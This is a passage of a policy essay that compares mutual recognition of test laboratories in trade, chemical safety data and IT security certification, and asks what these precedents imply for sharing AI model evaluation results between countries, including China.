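The measurement institutes also discuss AI with each other. Agnès Delaborde of LNE spoke about controlling generative AI through metrology at a meeting of institute directors (BIPM, *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology*, 2024). The programme for a BIPM workshop in March 2026 included a session on testing and certifying AI systems (BIPM, *AI in a metrological context*, 2026).

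The AI Standards Hub argues that measurement institutes would make good AI testers because they are independent of industry and already have an international network. The hub isn't disinterested, because NPL helped found it. NPL also says that its own centre should give the UK a competitive advantage, which is hard to reconcile with being a neutral tester. But the kilogram comparisons worked because each institute had to publish its result next to everyone else's, so they didn't depend on the institutes being neutral.

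No measurement institute appears to have organised a key comparison of a language model yet. NIST and LNE are well placed to organise the first. NIST took part in all three kilogram comparisons and houses the American office that tests AI models. LNE took part in two of those comparisons and belongs to INESIA, France's AI safety institute. In Britain and China, the measurement institutes are separate from the main AI testers, so NPL would have to work with UK AISI, and NIM with CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab.

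## Trade agreements that accept foreign test laboratories

A mutual recognition agreement obliges regulators to act on a foreign laboratory's results, whereas a key comparison can only show that the laboratory measures well. The European Union and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998. It worked for some products and failed for others, even though the governments and most of the wording were the same. The reasons for the difference suggest what an agreement on AI tests would need.

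### Testing to the other side's rules

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community (now the EU) and the United States took effect on 1 December that year. Each side agreed to accept results from the other's conformity assessment bodies, which are laboratories or certifiers authorized to judge whether a product meets a rule. The agreement covered six areas: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's stray radio emissions disturb other devices), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines and medical devices.

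These bodies test products against the importing country's rules: a laboratory in Munich checks them against American rules, and one in Ohio against European rules. Under Article 4, neither side has to adopt the other's standards or treat them as equivalent to its own, so two governments can sign such an agreement even if they disagree about what is safe.

Suppose a German company wants to sell a cordless telephone in the United States. Digital cordless phones use 1880–1900 megahertz in Europe and 1920–1930 megahertz in the United States, so the company has to make a separate American version. It can still have that version tested at home:

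1. Germany's economics ministry checks a Munich laboratory against the American requirements for test laboratories and designates it.
2. The European side proposes the laboratory to the United States, which has 60 days to accept or object. An objection needs documented evidence about the laboratory's competence or compliance.
3. If the United States accepts, the laboratory goes on a list in the agreement, along with the procedures it may carry out.
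4. The laboratory tests the phone against American limits and issues a report and a certificate.
5. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, recognises them without further testing.

The FCC keeps its authority over which products can be sold in the US. Under Article 15, each side sets its own level of protection and can take a dangerous or non-compliant product off sale, as long as it tells the other side within 15 days.

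Both sides must agree to add a laboratory to the list, but either can have one suspended. If the United States challenges the Munich laboratory in writing, with reasons, two joint committees have ten days each to settle the matter. If they fail, the United States can insist on suspension. Certificates issued before the suspension normally stay valid. The Joint Committee (2003), which runs the agreement, repeated this principle in a February decision. This arrangement would suit rivals, because neither would have to keep accepting results from a laboratory it no longer trusted.

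### Why radio tests worked and electrical safety tests did not

The table compares five of the six areas.

| Area | What each side would accept | Planned transition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility | Test reports and certificates from listed bodies | 2 years | In use, with new bodies joining the list as late as 2018 |
| Electrical safety | Tests by listed laboratories | Tied to telecommunications | EU suspended its obligations in January 2003 |
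| Medical devices | Factory audits and some product reviews by listed bodies | 3 years | Never came into full operation |
| Medicines | Factory inspections by government inspectors | 3 years | Began in November 2017 and covered every EU country by July 2019 |

Accepting foreign laboratories has worked best for radio tests. The Joint Committee (2018) was still adding laboratories for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility in June 2018, and NIST acts as the American notifying authority for both.

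The German phone's mains adapter would have been harder to get approved. American employers must generally use electrical equipment that a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory has approved. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, examines these independent laboratories before recognising them and audits them every year. Under the electrical safety annex, European laboratories could have gained the same status, and OSHA would have relied on European authorities to inspect them.

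That did not happen. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) gives the reasons. The Council complained that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories. It also considered that the United States had failed to maintain the legal authority for OSHA to rely on European inspections. The EU therefore suspended its obligations for electrical safety.

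The harder question was who would decide whether a laboratory was good enough. Measurement was probably not the problem, since a laboratory can measure a leaking current about as reliably as a stray radio signal. The FCC was already moving towards letting private certifiers approve equipment at home, which it decided to do in December 1998, so accepting foreign certifiers was a smaller step. OSHA would have had to let foreign ministries do inspections that it considered central to its own programme.

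The bargain was also uneven. Manufacturers of most low-voltage equipment can declare for themselves that it meets European rules, so American companies did not need a recognised laboratory to sell in Europe. A report from an American laboratory mattered mainly if a European authority challenged the product. But European companies needed an approved laboratory for equipment used in American workplaces. *Transatlantic MRAs* (Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, 2015) points out that if two regulatory systems differ too much at the outset, the conditions for recognition can become so strict that they defeat its purpose.

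The negotiators made matters worse by making one area depend on another. The telecommunications annex could not move to full operation until the United States and the EU had accepted a representative number of laboratories for electrical safety. The US trade representative's index, *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, lists an early decision to amend the transitional arrangements for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility, which may have removed this condition. An AI agreement would risk the same problem if it made the exchange of cyber evaluation scores depend on a settlement about models' answers to political questions.

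Pelkmans and Correia de Brito conclude that the agreement succeeded for only about one-fifth of the export flows at the time. The problems accumulated in three relatively competitive sectors that the EU had added to try to balance the negotiations.

### Letting manufacturers vouch for themselves

After the suspension, the EU asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity for electrical products instead. OSHA refused, and explained why in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). American law required substantial evidence that the change would still give workers a high degree of protection, and OSHA did not find such evidence.

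Underwriters Laboratories, a large American testing company, told OSHA that between 14% and 45% of products failed their first test, depending on the industry. The European Commission replied that manufacturers would also test prototypes and fix faults before selling anything. This objection is fair because the failure rates don't show how many faults manufacturers would have missed on their own. Underwriters Laboratories also earns money from the tests that OSHA requires, and it didn't explain how it had produced the figures. But the Commission had no data showing that manufacturers would catch as many faults, and the burden of proof fell on those who wanted the change.

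Cost was another obstacle. OSHA estimated that supervising manufacturers' declarations would cost it about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its laboratory programme. Under the laboratory programme, manufacturers pay for the tests and the laboratories inspect factories two to four times a year. If manufacturers declared their own products safe, OSHA would have to find unsafe ones after they went on sale.

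OSHA considered outside certification less important for cars, because a few large, well-known companies make most of them and recalls are extremely expensive. Electrical goods come from many manufacturers, some of them small and based abroad. Frontier AI looks more like the car industry in this respect, since few companies can train such models. Letting developers do much of the testing is therefore less risky than it would be for electrical goods. However, nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, which is a strong reason to want an outside test before release.

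In May 2023 the European manufacturers' association Orgalim (2023) called for talks on a new EU–US agreement for machinery and electrical equipment. Under such an agreement, each side would again accept tests by the other side's bodies, carried out against the importing market's requirements.

### Medical devices and the limits of delegation

Under the medical devices annex, regulators would have delegated more. Private European bodies would have audited factories for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and reviewed applications for selected devices of low to medium risk. American bodies would have done similar work for Europe.

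After three years of preparation, neither side was ready to list any bodies, according to the FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written with NIST and the European Commission. The Joint Committee extended the transition by two years. In the following year, the FDA confirmed that one British and one German body met its criteria. The FDA also took part in six joint audits with European auditors, and the British body carried out two inspections alone. At that pace, building a useful list would have taken many years.

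Some consumer groups opposed these agreements altogether. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of American and European consumer organisations, called it unacceptable to hand domestic regulatory duties to private bodies in another country, and warned that tying two systems together could make standards harder to improve. The agreement leaves each side free to raise its standards, but a regulator that changes its tests also has to make sure that every listed foreign laboratory can carry them out, which could discourage changes. This would affect AI evaluators more than most, because they need to replace their tests often.

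Wider cooperation among regulators has since superseded the annex. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can serve regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan, though each regulator still decides what to do with the findings.

### Medicines, where governments inspected the inspectors

The medicines annex dealt with factory inspections by governments, not tests by private laboratories. The FDA and its European counterparts would normally accept each other's inspection reports, but each would still decide for itself which medicines to allow. Under the 1998 text, their systems had to be "sufficiently comparable" but did not need identical procedures.

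The three-year transition, due to end in 2001, did not lead to working recognition. The two sides made progress only after the US Congress in 2012 gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. From May 2014, FDA officials observed audits of inspectorates in EU countries, and European officials assessed the FDA.

A revised annex came into force on 1 November 2017. The FDA first recognised the authorities of eight EU countries and added others as it finished assessing them. It recognised the last of the 28 on 11 July 2019, more than 20 years after the original agreement took effect. After that, European importers no longer had to retest each batch of medicine from the United States. The arrangement initially excluded some products, including vaccines.

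This is a closer precedent for AI institutes than the radio tests, because most of the parties would again be public bodies judging each other's competence. The FDA could assess European countries separately, accepting French inspections while it was still assessing German ones. Likewise, once CAISI's staff had watched the Japanese institute work, CAISI could accept that institute's cyber results before it was ready to accept anyone else's. The slow start is discouraging, but the assessments themselves took only about five years.

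### Who checks the laboratories

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have a limited duty to accept foreign tests even without a special agreement. Article 6 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires them to do so "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedures differ from their own. But the importing government must first be satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance, which leaves it plenty of room to refuse. Article 6 also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements and treats accreditation as evidence of a laboratory's competence.

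China, the EU and the United States are all WTO members, so the duty applies between them. However, it may not apply to much of AI, because the agreement covers goods, and a chatbot that people use through a website looks more like a service.

Accreditation means that an outside body has examined a laboratory and confirmed that it can carry out particular tests. The usual standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires competent staff, suitable equipment, validated methods, estimates of uncertainty and protection from outside pressure. Accreditation applies only to the tests it lists, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't use that accreditation to show that it can measure mercury.

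The accreditation bodies also examine each other. For about 25 years they did so through two international organisations: ILAC, which covered laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF, which covered certifiers. Teams of foreign assessors visited each national body, and the bodies that passed agreed to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over the work of both organisations on 1 January 2026.

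China's national accreditation service, CNAS, had signed both arrangements, and NIST's laboratory accreditation programme had signed the ILAC one. NIST, which also houses the US AI testing office, has therefore already been in a system that treats Chinese and American laboratory accreditations as equivalent. This system is separate from the CIPM arrangement between national measurement institutes, but the two support each other because accredited laboratories need equipment whose calibration traces back to a national standard.

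An AI laboratory could seek accreditation for a specific test, such as measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests in English. An assessor might ask how the laboratory would detect that a model had never called the scoring tool, the fault that spoiled Japan's first test of GLM-5.3. But accreditation would mainly show that the laboratory can carry out its stated method, not that the method predicts how a model behaves in use.

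Regulators can also reject an accredited laboratory for reasons unrelated to its competence. In May 2025, mainly out of concern for national security, the FCC voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by governments that the United States classes as foreign adversaries, including China's. In September it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven such laboratories.

### What China has agreed to recognise

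China and New Zealand signed an agreement similar to the transatlantic one in 2008, alongside their free trade agreement. It covers electrical and electronic equipment. Approved bodies in New Zealand can assess products against China's compulsory certification rules, and Chinese bodies can do the same for New Zealand's rules. Again, the two countries' rules do not have to match.

The agreement covers hazards such as electric shock and radio interference, but not the output or actions of software. For example, a smart speaker could arrive in Auckland with recognised evidence that it is electrically safe, but no such evidence about the advice it will give.

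China has no general agreement of this kind with the EU or the United States, but it has an aviation safety agreement with each. The American and Chinese aviation authorities agreed on detailed procedures for recognising each other's approvals in 2017, and an EU–China agreement took effect in September 2020. Rival governments can evidently cooperate on safety certificates when aircraft have to cross borders. Approval is still not automatic, though, and in April 2025 the head of the EU's aviation safety agency said that certifying the C919, a Chinese airliner, would take another three to six years.

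Chinese test data can also contribute to an American certificate without a treaty between the two governments. OSHA lets the laboratories it recognises use reports from laboratories in the IECEE CB scheme, an international scheme for electrical equipment in which China takes part. The recognised laboratory remains responsible for approving the product and authorising the use of its mark, and it is accountable to OSHA if the Chinese data turn out to be wrong.

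Pelkmans and Correia de Brito found that businesses often preferred alternatives to formal agreements to accept foreign test laboratories, because the alternatives were cheaper and faster and used equally qualified testers. AI evaluators could copy these alternatives more easily than a treaty. For example, UK AISI could spot-check a Chinese laboratory's results on an open-weight model and publish a conclusion under its own name.

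### How an index of 24 countries scores recognition

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The report assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. The project's leaders are Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge.

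The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. A "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched. They then placed each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest), on each of 22 indicators. They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

One indicator combines mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) reached Tier S or A on it.

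That figure is a poor measure of recognition. Only one of the indicator's six questions is directly about recognition. It asks whether the national accreditation body has signed an ILAC or IAF arrangement. A yes counts only towards Tier S, which requires a yes to all six questions. A country can reach Tier A through joint investigations, rulings on foreign AI providers and a complaints procedure, without recognising any foreign certificates. A country that has signed the accreditation arrangements but meets none of the other conditions is placed in Tier D.

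The accreditation question isn't specific to AI either, so a country could get a yes because its accreditation body assesses food laboratories well. A more useful question is whether any regulator in the country has accepted a foreign AI test in place of its own. The World Internet Conference itself recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results.

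### What Article 39 of the AI Act allows

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a conformity assessment body outside the EU can do the work of a European "notified body", an organisation that checks certain products before they go on sale. The EU must first have an agreement with the body's country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

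Relatively few AI systems need such a check. The Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, but companies can assess most of those systems themselves. Notified bodies mainly deal with two groups:

- biometric systems, such as software that identifies people from camera footage, if the company has not fully applied the relevant European standards
- AI that forms a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, such as some lifts

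A separate chapter of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3, and it does not require a certificate from a notified body. Developers assess these models themselves, often under the Code of Practice, which has no common pass mark that a foreign laboratory could certify a model against. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

Article 39 could still affect a general-purpose model indirectly. If a company built GLM-5.3 into a biometric system, a notified body might have to check that system. The body's certificate would cover the system for its intended use, not other products based on GLM-5.3.

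### What a laboratory in Shanghai would need

Suppose a company in Hangzhou makes software that identifies people from camera footage and wants a Shanghai laboratory to approve it for Europe. This would first require an agreement between the EU and China that covers the AI Act, and none exists. China could not rely on the EU's agreement with the United States either, because under Article 19 of that agreement, neither side is bound by the other's deals with other countries.

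The EU would then have to trust whichever Chinese authority chose and supervised the laboratory. The electrical safety annex broke down over this kind of trust, even between allies. European officials would probably insist on joint visits to the laboratory, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask for the same access in Europe.

The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider and of the provider's competitors, which would rule out some candidates. Shanghai AI Lab develops its own models, so it could face a conflict of interest when testing other companies' AI. A commercial testing company that makes no AI would be a stronger candidate, especially if CNAS had accredited it for the relevant European tests.

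The laboratory would also need access to confidential material, because a notified body may have to examine technical documents and, in some cases, training data. A Hangzhou company might readily give these to a laboratory in Shanghai, but Chinese controls on exporting data could prevent European officials from seeing them. A European developer would worry about giving such material to a Chinese laboratory, because Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

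After certification, someone would have to check that the company was still selling the version the laboratory had tested. American laboratories do this for electrical goods by returning to the factory. An AI laboratory could compare the product's hash with the tested version's and repeat some tests after each significant update.

The 1998 agreement set transition periods of two to three years for most areas. At one new model every two months, Z.ai alone could release 12 to 18 models in that time. But such an agreement lists laboratories, not products, which would make the delay less damaging.

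Today, the Hangzhou company can more simply apply to a notified body in Europe. That body might be able to subcontract some tests to a Shanghai laboratory and take responsibility for the result. But under the Act, subcontractors must meet the requirements for notified bodies, which include being established under the law of an EU country. Read literally, this could exclude the Shanghai laboratory. A developer of a general-purpose model could instead hire the laboratory as an outside evaluator, if it met the conditions in the Code. The AI Office would decide how much weight to give the laboratory's report.

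Recognition might be easier to define in the other direction, because the Chinese standard for chatbots has fixed pass marks. A laboratory in Paris could run the standard's refusal tests and grade answers about Taiwan by the standard's rules without endorsing Beijing's position, just as the Munich laboratory can apply American radio limits without thinking them better than Germany's. China would have to agree to accept the results, and the Cyberspace Administration could still block the chatbot. Some European laboratories would probably refuse the work. The United States has no federal pass mark for general-purpose models, so a similar agreement could not cover American approval of them.

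## Shared chemical test data and shared security certificates

A Paris laboratory that ran China's refusal tests on a chatbot could send Chinese officials the results and let them judge, or send a certificate stating that the chatbot had passed. Governments have decades of experience with both approaches, through two systems that do not include China. The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 38 mostly wealthy democracies, accept each other's chemical safety data but draw their own conclusions from it. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, 36 countries accept each other's certificates for the security of IT products.

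### One study, many decisions

A company in Osaka that wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan, Germany and the United States has to show all three governments whether the pesticide causes mutations, and it can use the same study for all three. The OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981) requires members to accept the data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The decision is the basis of the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system.

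A test guideline describes how to carry out one kind of test. The usual first test for mutations uses bacteria that cannot make an amino acid they need. The laboratory exposes at least five strains to at least five concentrations of the chemical and counts the colonies that grow, because only bacteria that have mutated to make the amino acid can grow. It also tests a chemical known to cause mutations, called a positive control, to confirm that the test works. And it checks whether the chemical being tested is killing the bacteria, because dead bacteria can't show mutations. Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 needed a similar check that the model was calling the scoring tool.

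Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) requires each study to have a named director who is responsible for it, a plan written before work starts, and quality assurance staff who work independently of the study. The laboratory must also keep the raw data. According to OECD (2015), the principles concern the testing process, not the substance or the scientific approach, so the 1997 principles still apply to tests invented since. GLP doesn't require a laboratory to be independent of the chemical's maker. Companies pay for most of these studies and can do them in their own laboratories.

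A government that receives such a study cannot ask for it to be repeated, but it can still interpret the results differently, ask for other tests or ban the product. The EU decided in 2004 to ban the weedkiller atrazine because levels in groundwater could exceed its limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre for any pesticide. American farmers kept using atrazine, and the US limit for it in drinking water is 3 micrograms per litre, 30 times the EU's groundwater limit. More laboratory studies would not have removed that difference.

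### Inspecting the inspectors

Under OECD guidance, other countries have to accept a study only if the laboratory followed the guidelines and GLP, a national programme inspected the laboratory, and that programme passed an OECD evaluation.

The national inspectors visit laboratories periodically and audit finished studies by tracing the reported figures back to the raw data. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries watch them carry out a full inspection, and a working group of all the inspectorates reviews the visitors' report. The German regulator therefore relies on the Japanese inspectors and doesn't need to visit the laboratory in Osaka.

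The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data* shows seven OECD members without a successful evaluation, including Chile, Iceland and Luxembourg. These members must accept data from evaluated countries, which don't have to accept theirs in return. Acceptance can also depend on the type of product. Argentina's status covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other countries don't have to accept its studies of medicines.

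Countries outside the OECD join in stages. A newcomer first agrees to accept other countries' data while it sets up its inspections, but those countries do not have to accept its data in return. After a successful visit, the OECD can invite it to become a full adherent with the same rights and duties as a member. According to the OECD, Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full adherents.

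Fraud was one reason for creating GLP. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory in Illinois, had fabricated or badly mishandled safety studies. American and Canadian regulators reviewed pesticide studies from the laboratory, found most of them invalid, and required manufacturers to replace important ones. A court convicted three former managers in 1983. Regulators in many countries had relied on the laboratory without any regular way of checking it.

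Governments can stop trusting one study or laboratory without rejecting the whole country's data. Inspectors can now attach a statement of the faults to a study, recommend that regulators reject it, or remove the laboratory from their programme. A foreign government with good reason to doubt a study can ask the inspectorate in the laboratory's country about it. If a whole inspectorate failed its evaluation, other countries would no longer have to accept data from its laboratories.

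### What the savings estimate depends on

In the 2019 edition of *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, the OECD says that the system saves governments and industry about €309 million a year. This is a net figure for the OECD's whole environment, health and safety programme, based on savings of about €318 million and costs of about €8 million. Nearly two-thirds of the savings came from pesticides.

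On average, companies introduced 11 new pesticides a year, each with about €21.5 million of testing, in 3.5 regions of the world. Drawing on industry surveys, the OECD assumed that without common rules each additional region would reject 35% of the data and require new tests. The saving is therefore

11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million.

The 35% is the least certain number, because nobody can observe what countries would have done without the system. If they had rejected only 10%, the saving on pesticides would have been about €59 million. The OECD considers its estimate conservative, since countries probably wouldn't accept so much data from methods other than their own. It also estimates that the programme spares about 33,000 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

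The same argument is much weaker for AI tests that are as cheap to repeat as ExploitBench. Sharing data would help more with closed models, because a foreign institute often can't get the version without safeguards at any price. It would also help with studies of whether a model enables beginners to do dangerous laboratory work, which need many volunteers and months of supervision. GLP isn't a ready template for these studies because it excludes research with human subjects.

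### Chinese laboratories with foreign inspectors

China has long been interested in MAD. It attended the OECD's GLP working group as an observer in 2005, according to AgroPages, a trade publication. Its drug, agriculture and environment authorities each issued GLP rules shortly before or in the years after, and JD Supra reported that the Chinese authority responsible for laboratories was trying to bring them into the OECD system. But China is still not an adherent.

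Some individual Chinese laboratories have obtained OECD GLP certificates, although China is outside the OECD system for sharing test data. Polish inspectors visited two sites of the Chinese drug-testing company JOINN in September 2025, and both received certificates, according to JOINN. The Suzhou site had first passed in 2015. A certificate may help persuade a foreign regulator to accept a laboratory's data, but the OECD states that members need not accept data from a country outside the system, even if a member has inspected the laboratory.

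As a result, Chinese exporters often have to pay for the same tests twice, according to ChemLinked, a regulatory news service. China also objects to the lack of reciprocity. ChemLinked's *China Pesticide Registration* reported from a 2017 conference that the country would stop accepting foreign pesticide data unless the acceptance was mutual.

American regulators deal with Chinese laboratories directly. In 2025, after finding falsified or otherwise invalid results, the FDA announced that it would reject all study data from two Chinese companies that test medical devices until they corrected the problems. The FDA did not need a treaty to do this, and it did not reject data from other Chinese laboratories. But it had to find the faults itself because it had no agreement to rely on Chinese inspectors.

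### Certificates for firewalls and smart cards

The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of IT products. A company first writes a "security target", which states what its product protects, against whom and under what conditions. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document. A national certification body, usually part of the government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Foreign buyers can read the certificate and a public report but not the laboratory's full findings.

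A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. Buyers can use it to compare products that meet the same profile. The profile's assumptions matter as much as the certificate. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed non-hostile, well-managed users. The certificate was therefore little evidence of how well Windows 2000 would resist attacks from the internet.

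The seven evaluation assurance levels describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. At level 2, evaluators see some design information and look for weaknesses that an attacker with basic means could exploit. At level 4, they also examine source code and consider somewhat stronger attackers. Level 7 requires formal mathematical methods.

Evaluators define "basic" by adding up points for the attacker's time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. Under version 3.1 of the method, an expert scores 6 points and up to a month of work scores 4, while public information, unlimited access and standard equipment score nothing. An attack with these requirements scores 10, one point above the basic range, so a product open to it could still pass at level 2. If a beginner could carry out the same attack in a day with a downloaded AI model, and evaluators counted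 the model as standard equipment, the score would fall to zero and the same, unchanged product should fail.

AI evaluators could use a similar scoring system for safeguards. Two institutes could then report how much effort a jailbreak took, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. Evaluators would have to revise the points often, because each new open-weight model can change what a beginner can do.

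### Why members recognise less than they used to

Until 2014 the members recognised certificates up to level 4. Under the arrangement they signed that year, they normally recognise them only up to level 2. They recognise deeper checks, up to level 4, only if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", which governments, laboratories and companies write together. The change was meant to make results more comparable, because a deep evaluation depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement, while a collaborative profile comes with detailed instructions for each check.

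A laboratory can still evaluate products above the limit for its own country. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) often certifies smart-card chips well above it. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that other members then recognise the results only up to the limit. A group of European countries agreed separately to recognise smart-card certificates up to level 7. They had worked together on such cards for years, which probably made it easier to trust evaluations that are hard to check from outside.

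The arrangement also has an exception for national security, so recognition is weakest where a hidden flaw could do the most harm. A member can decline to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with its law, and in particular if the product will be used to protect classified information.

Governments can also recognise a certificate and still refuse the product. In 2020 Spain's certification body gave software for Huawei's 5G base stations a level 4 certificate. That July, Britain announced that it would ban purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year. It cited American sanctions that would force Huawei to change its chip supply, which made the security of future equipment harder to assess. The Spanish certificate applied to only one software version, so it could not resolve that concern.

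About half of the members issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) counts 18 issuing schemes in March 2023 and 36 participants in August 2025. The newcomers it lists since 2017 all joined as accepting members. Poland became an issuing member in February 2023, after about four years. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and became an accepting member. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British buyers or developers wanted certificates. New Zealand also stopped issuing them in October 2021.

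Members that accept security certificates but don't issue them save the cost of a national scheme, but they have less opportunity to check other members' work. Kenya and Canada had the same limitation in the joint AI tests.

### A flaw that the evaluators missed

In October 2017 researchers led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reported a serious weakness in a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon. To save time, the library chose the secret prime numbers used to make encryption keys from a small and recognisable set, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the matching public keys. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common length, would cost at most about $20,000–40,000 in rented computing.

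BSI had certified chips with the flawed library at level 5 and above. Estonia used the chips in about 760,000 identity cards, which people needed for digital signatures and online public services. It suspended the cards' digital certificates on 3 November and moved users to another encryption method. Other members continued to recognise German security certificates in general.

That was reasonable if the flaw was an isolated miss, but one miss is little evidence either way about a certification body's competence. The members judge competence through a separate procedure, in which experts from other countries assess each issuing body about every five years. The arrangement's management committee can act if a body no longer meets the requirements. Britain and New Zealand, the members best known for giving up their issuing role, did so voluntarily.

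Individual certificates also expire. According to Common Criteria, the members decided in 2017 to archive them after five years unless the issuing body extends their validity. A user with a faulty card can't wait that long, so in practice the manufacturer's warning and the user's response matter more than the certificate's status.

### China's separate security scheme

China has adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, but has not joined the arrangement. Its own bodies evaluate and certify products. Under the Cybersecurity Law, companies must have certain network equipment and security products certified or tested by a qualified Chinese institution before selling them in China.

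A Californian company with a Common Criteria certificate for its firewall therefore has to go through the Chinese process as well, even though both sides use closely related criteria. Huawei obtained its certificate from a Spanish body because no Chinese body can issue one that the members recognise. Sharing a standard evidently does not settle who may certify products against it. If Chinese and American institutes agreed on a common AI benchmark, they would still have to settle who may apply it.

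A Chinese application would be harder to handle here than in MAD, because evaluators may ask to see source code and detailed designs, which intelligence agencies can use to find weaknesses. Pesticide studies also contain trade secrets, but they don't help anyone break into government computer systems.

### What AI institutes could copy from the chemical system

Much of what AI institutes produce is more like chemical test data than a security certificate. Governments can share refusal rates, transcripts or success rates on hacking tasks without agreeing on whether the model is acceptable. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system has worked this way since 1981 among countries that tolerate very different levels of pesticide.

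The institutes have neither agreed test guidelines nor an inspectorate, the two things that make the chemical data acceptable. The Network's *Best Practice* gives general advice but leaves each institute to choose prompts and settings. A guideline for a cyber test would have to fix the number of attempts, the token limit and the checks for a broken scaffold. In chemicals, laboratories do the tests and a separate body inspects the laboratories. CAISI, UK AISI and Shanghai AI Lab run tests themselves, so someone else would have to inspect them.

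Existing inspectorates could provide staff and experience. Singapore's accreditation council already runs a Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) programme that the OECD has evaluated, and Brazil's national measurement institute runs its own. Neither has inspected AI tests under GLP, so they would need AI specialists.

An inspector could pick scored answers at random and trace each one back to the prompt, the model version and the transcript. If 5% of an institute's records contained a serious fault, a sample of 20 would include at least one faulty record 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. A sample of 60 would do so about 95% of the time. Two or three people could check that many on a visit of a few days, though they would miss a fault that affected every answer but did not show in the records.

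Inspection would also help when test questions are kept private. An inspector from a third country could read PortBench in CAISI's offices and report whether its tasks were sound, without taking a copy. DeepSeek would then have some assurance about the test that lowered its rating. The Polish visits to JOINN suggest that Chinese laboratories will open their records to foreign inspectors when they have a commercial reason to. An AI institute with ties to the state may be less willing.

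MAD covers ordinary commercial products, so its record does not prove that rivals would share data on dangerous capabilities. A study of whether an AI model helps people make a pathogen could help an attacker. Governments might share the success rates and keep the protocols secret, but an inspector would need to see the protocols. The comparison with chemicals is much closer for tests of whether a model refuses everyday harmful requests, such as help with fraud.

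### Where AI verdicts resemble security certificates

A statement that a model's safeguards can withstand attack is more like a Common Criteria certificate. It depends on how hard the evaluators tried and which attackers they considered, and a foreign reader has little information about either. CAICT's certificates belong in this group, especially when the public results omit the models' names.

An agreement on such verdicts would probably develop the same limits. Governments would recognise each other's shallow, standard checks but judge anything deeper themselves. They would also want an exception for national security, which could cover the main subjects of frontier AI testing, namely cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A certificate might then be binding only for risks that governments consider minor.

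A common profile could still be useful for those smaller risks. For a customer service chatbot, it might require the model to protect users' personal data from an attacker who uses public jailbreaks and has one day to work. Two laboratories could apply it and get comparable results. The certificate would not be evidence that the model could resist a determined intelligence agency. Given the Windows 2000 case, its first page should state the assumed attacker.

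### Products that change and tests that wear out

A chemical stays the same after it is tested. If the Osaka company changed a pesticide's active ingredient, it would have a different substance and need new data. But an AI developer can change a hosted model without changing its name, and users can retrain an open-weight model in ways its developer never tested.

Under the Common Criteria, a company that makes a minor change to a certified product describes the change and its effect on security, and the certification body can extend the certificate without a full evaluation. A major change requires a new evaluation. This procedure works reasonably well for a firewall, where engineers can often say which parts an update affects. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because further training can alter the model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the purpose of the training. Even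 a small update would require repeating at least some tests of refusals and dangerous capabilities.

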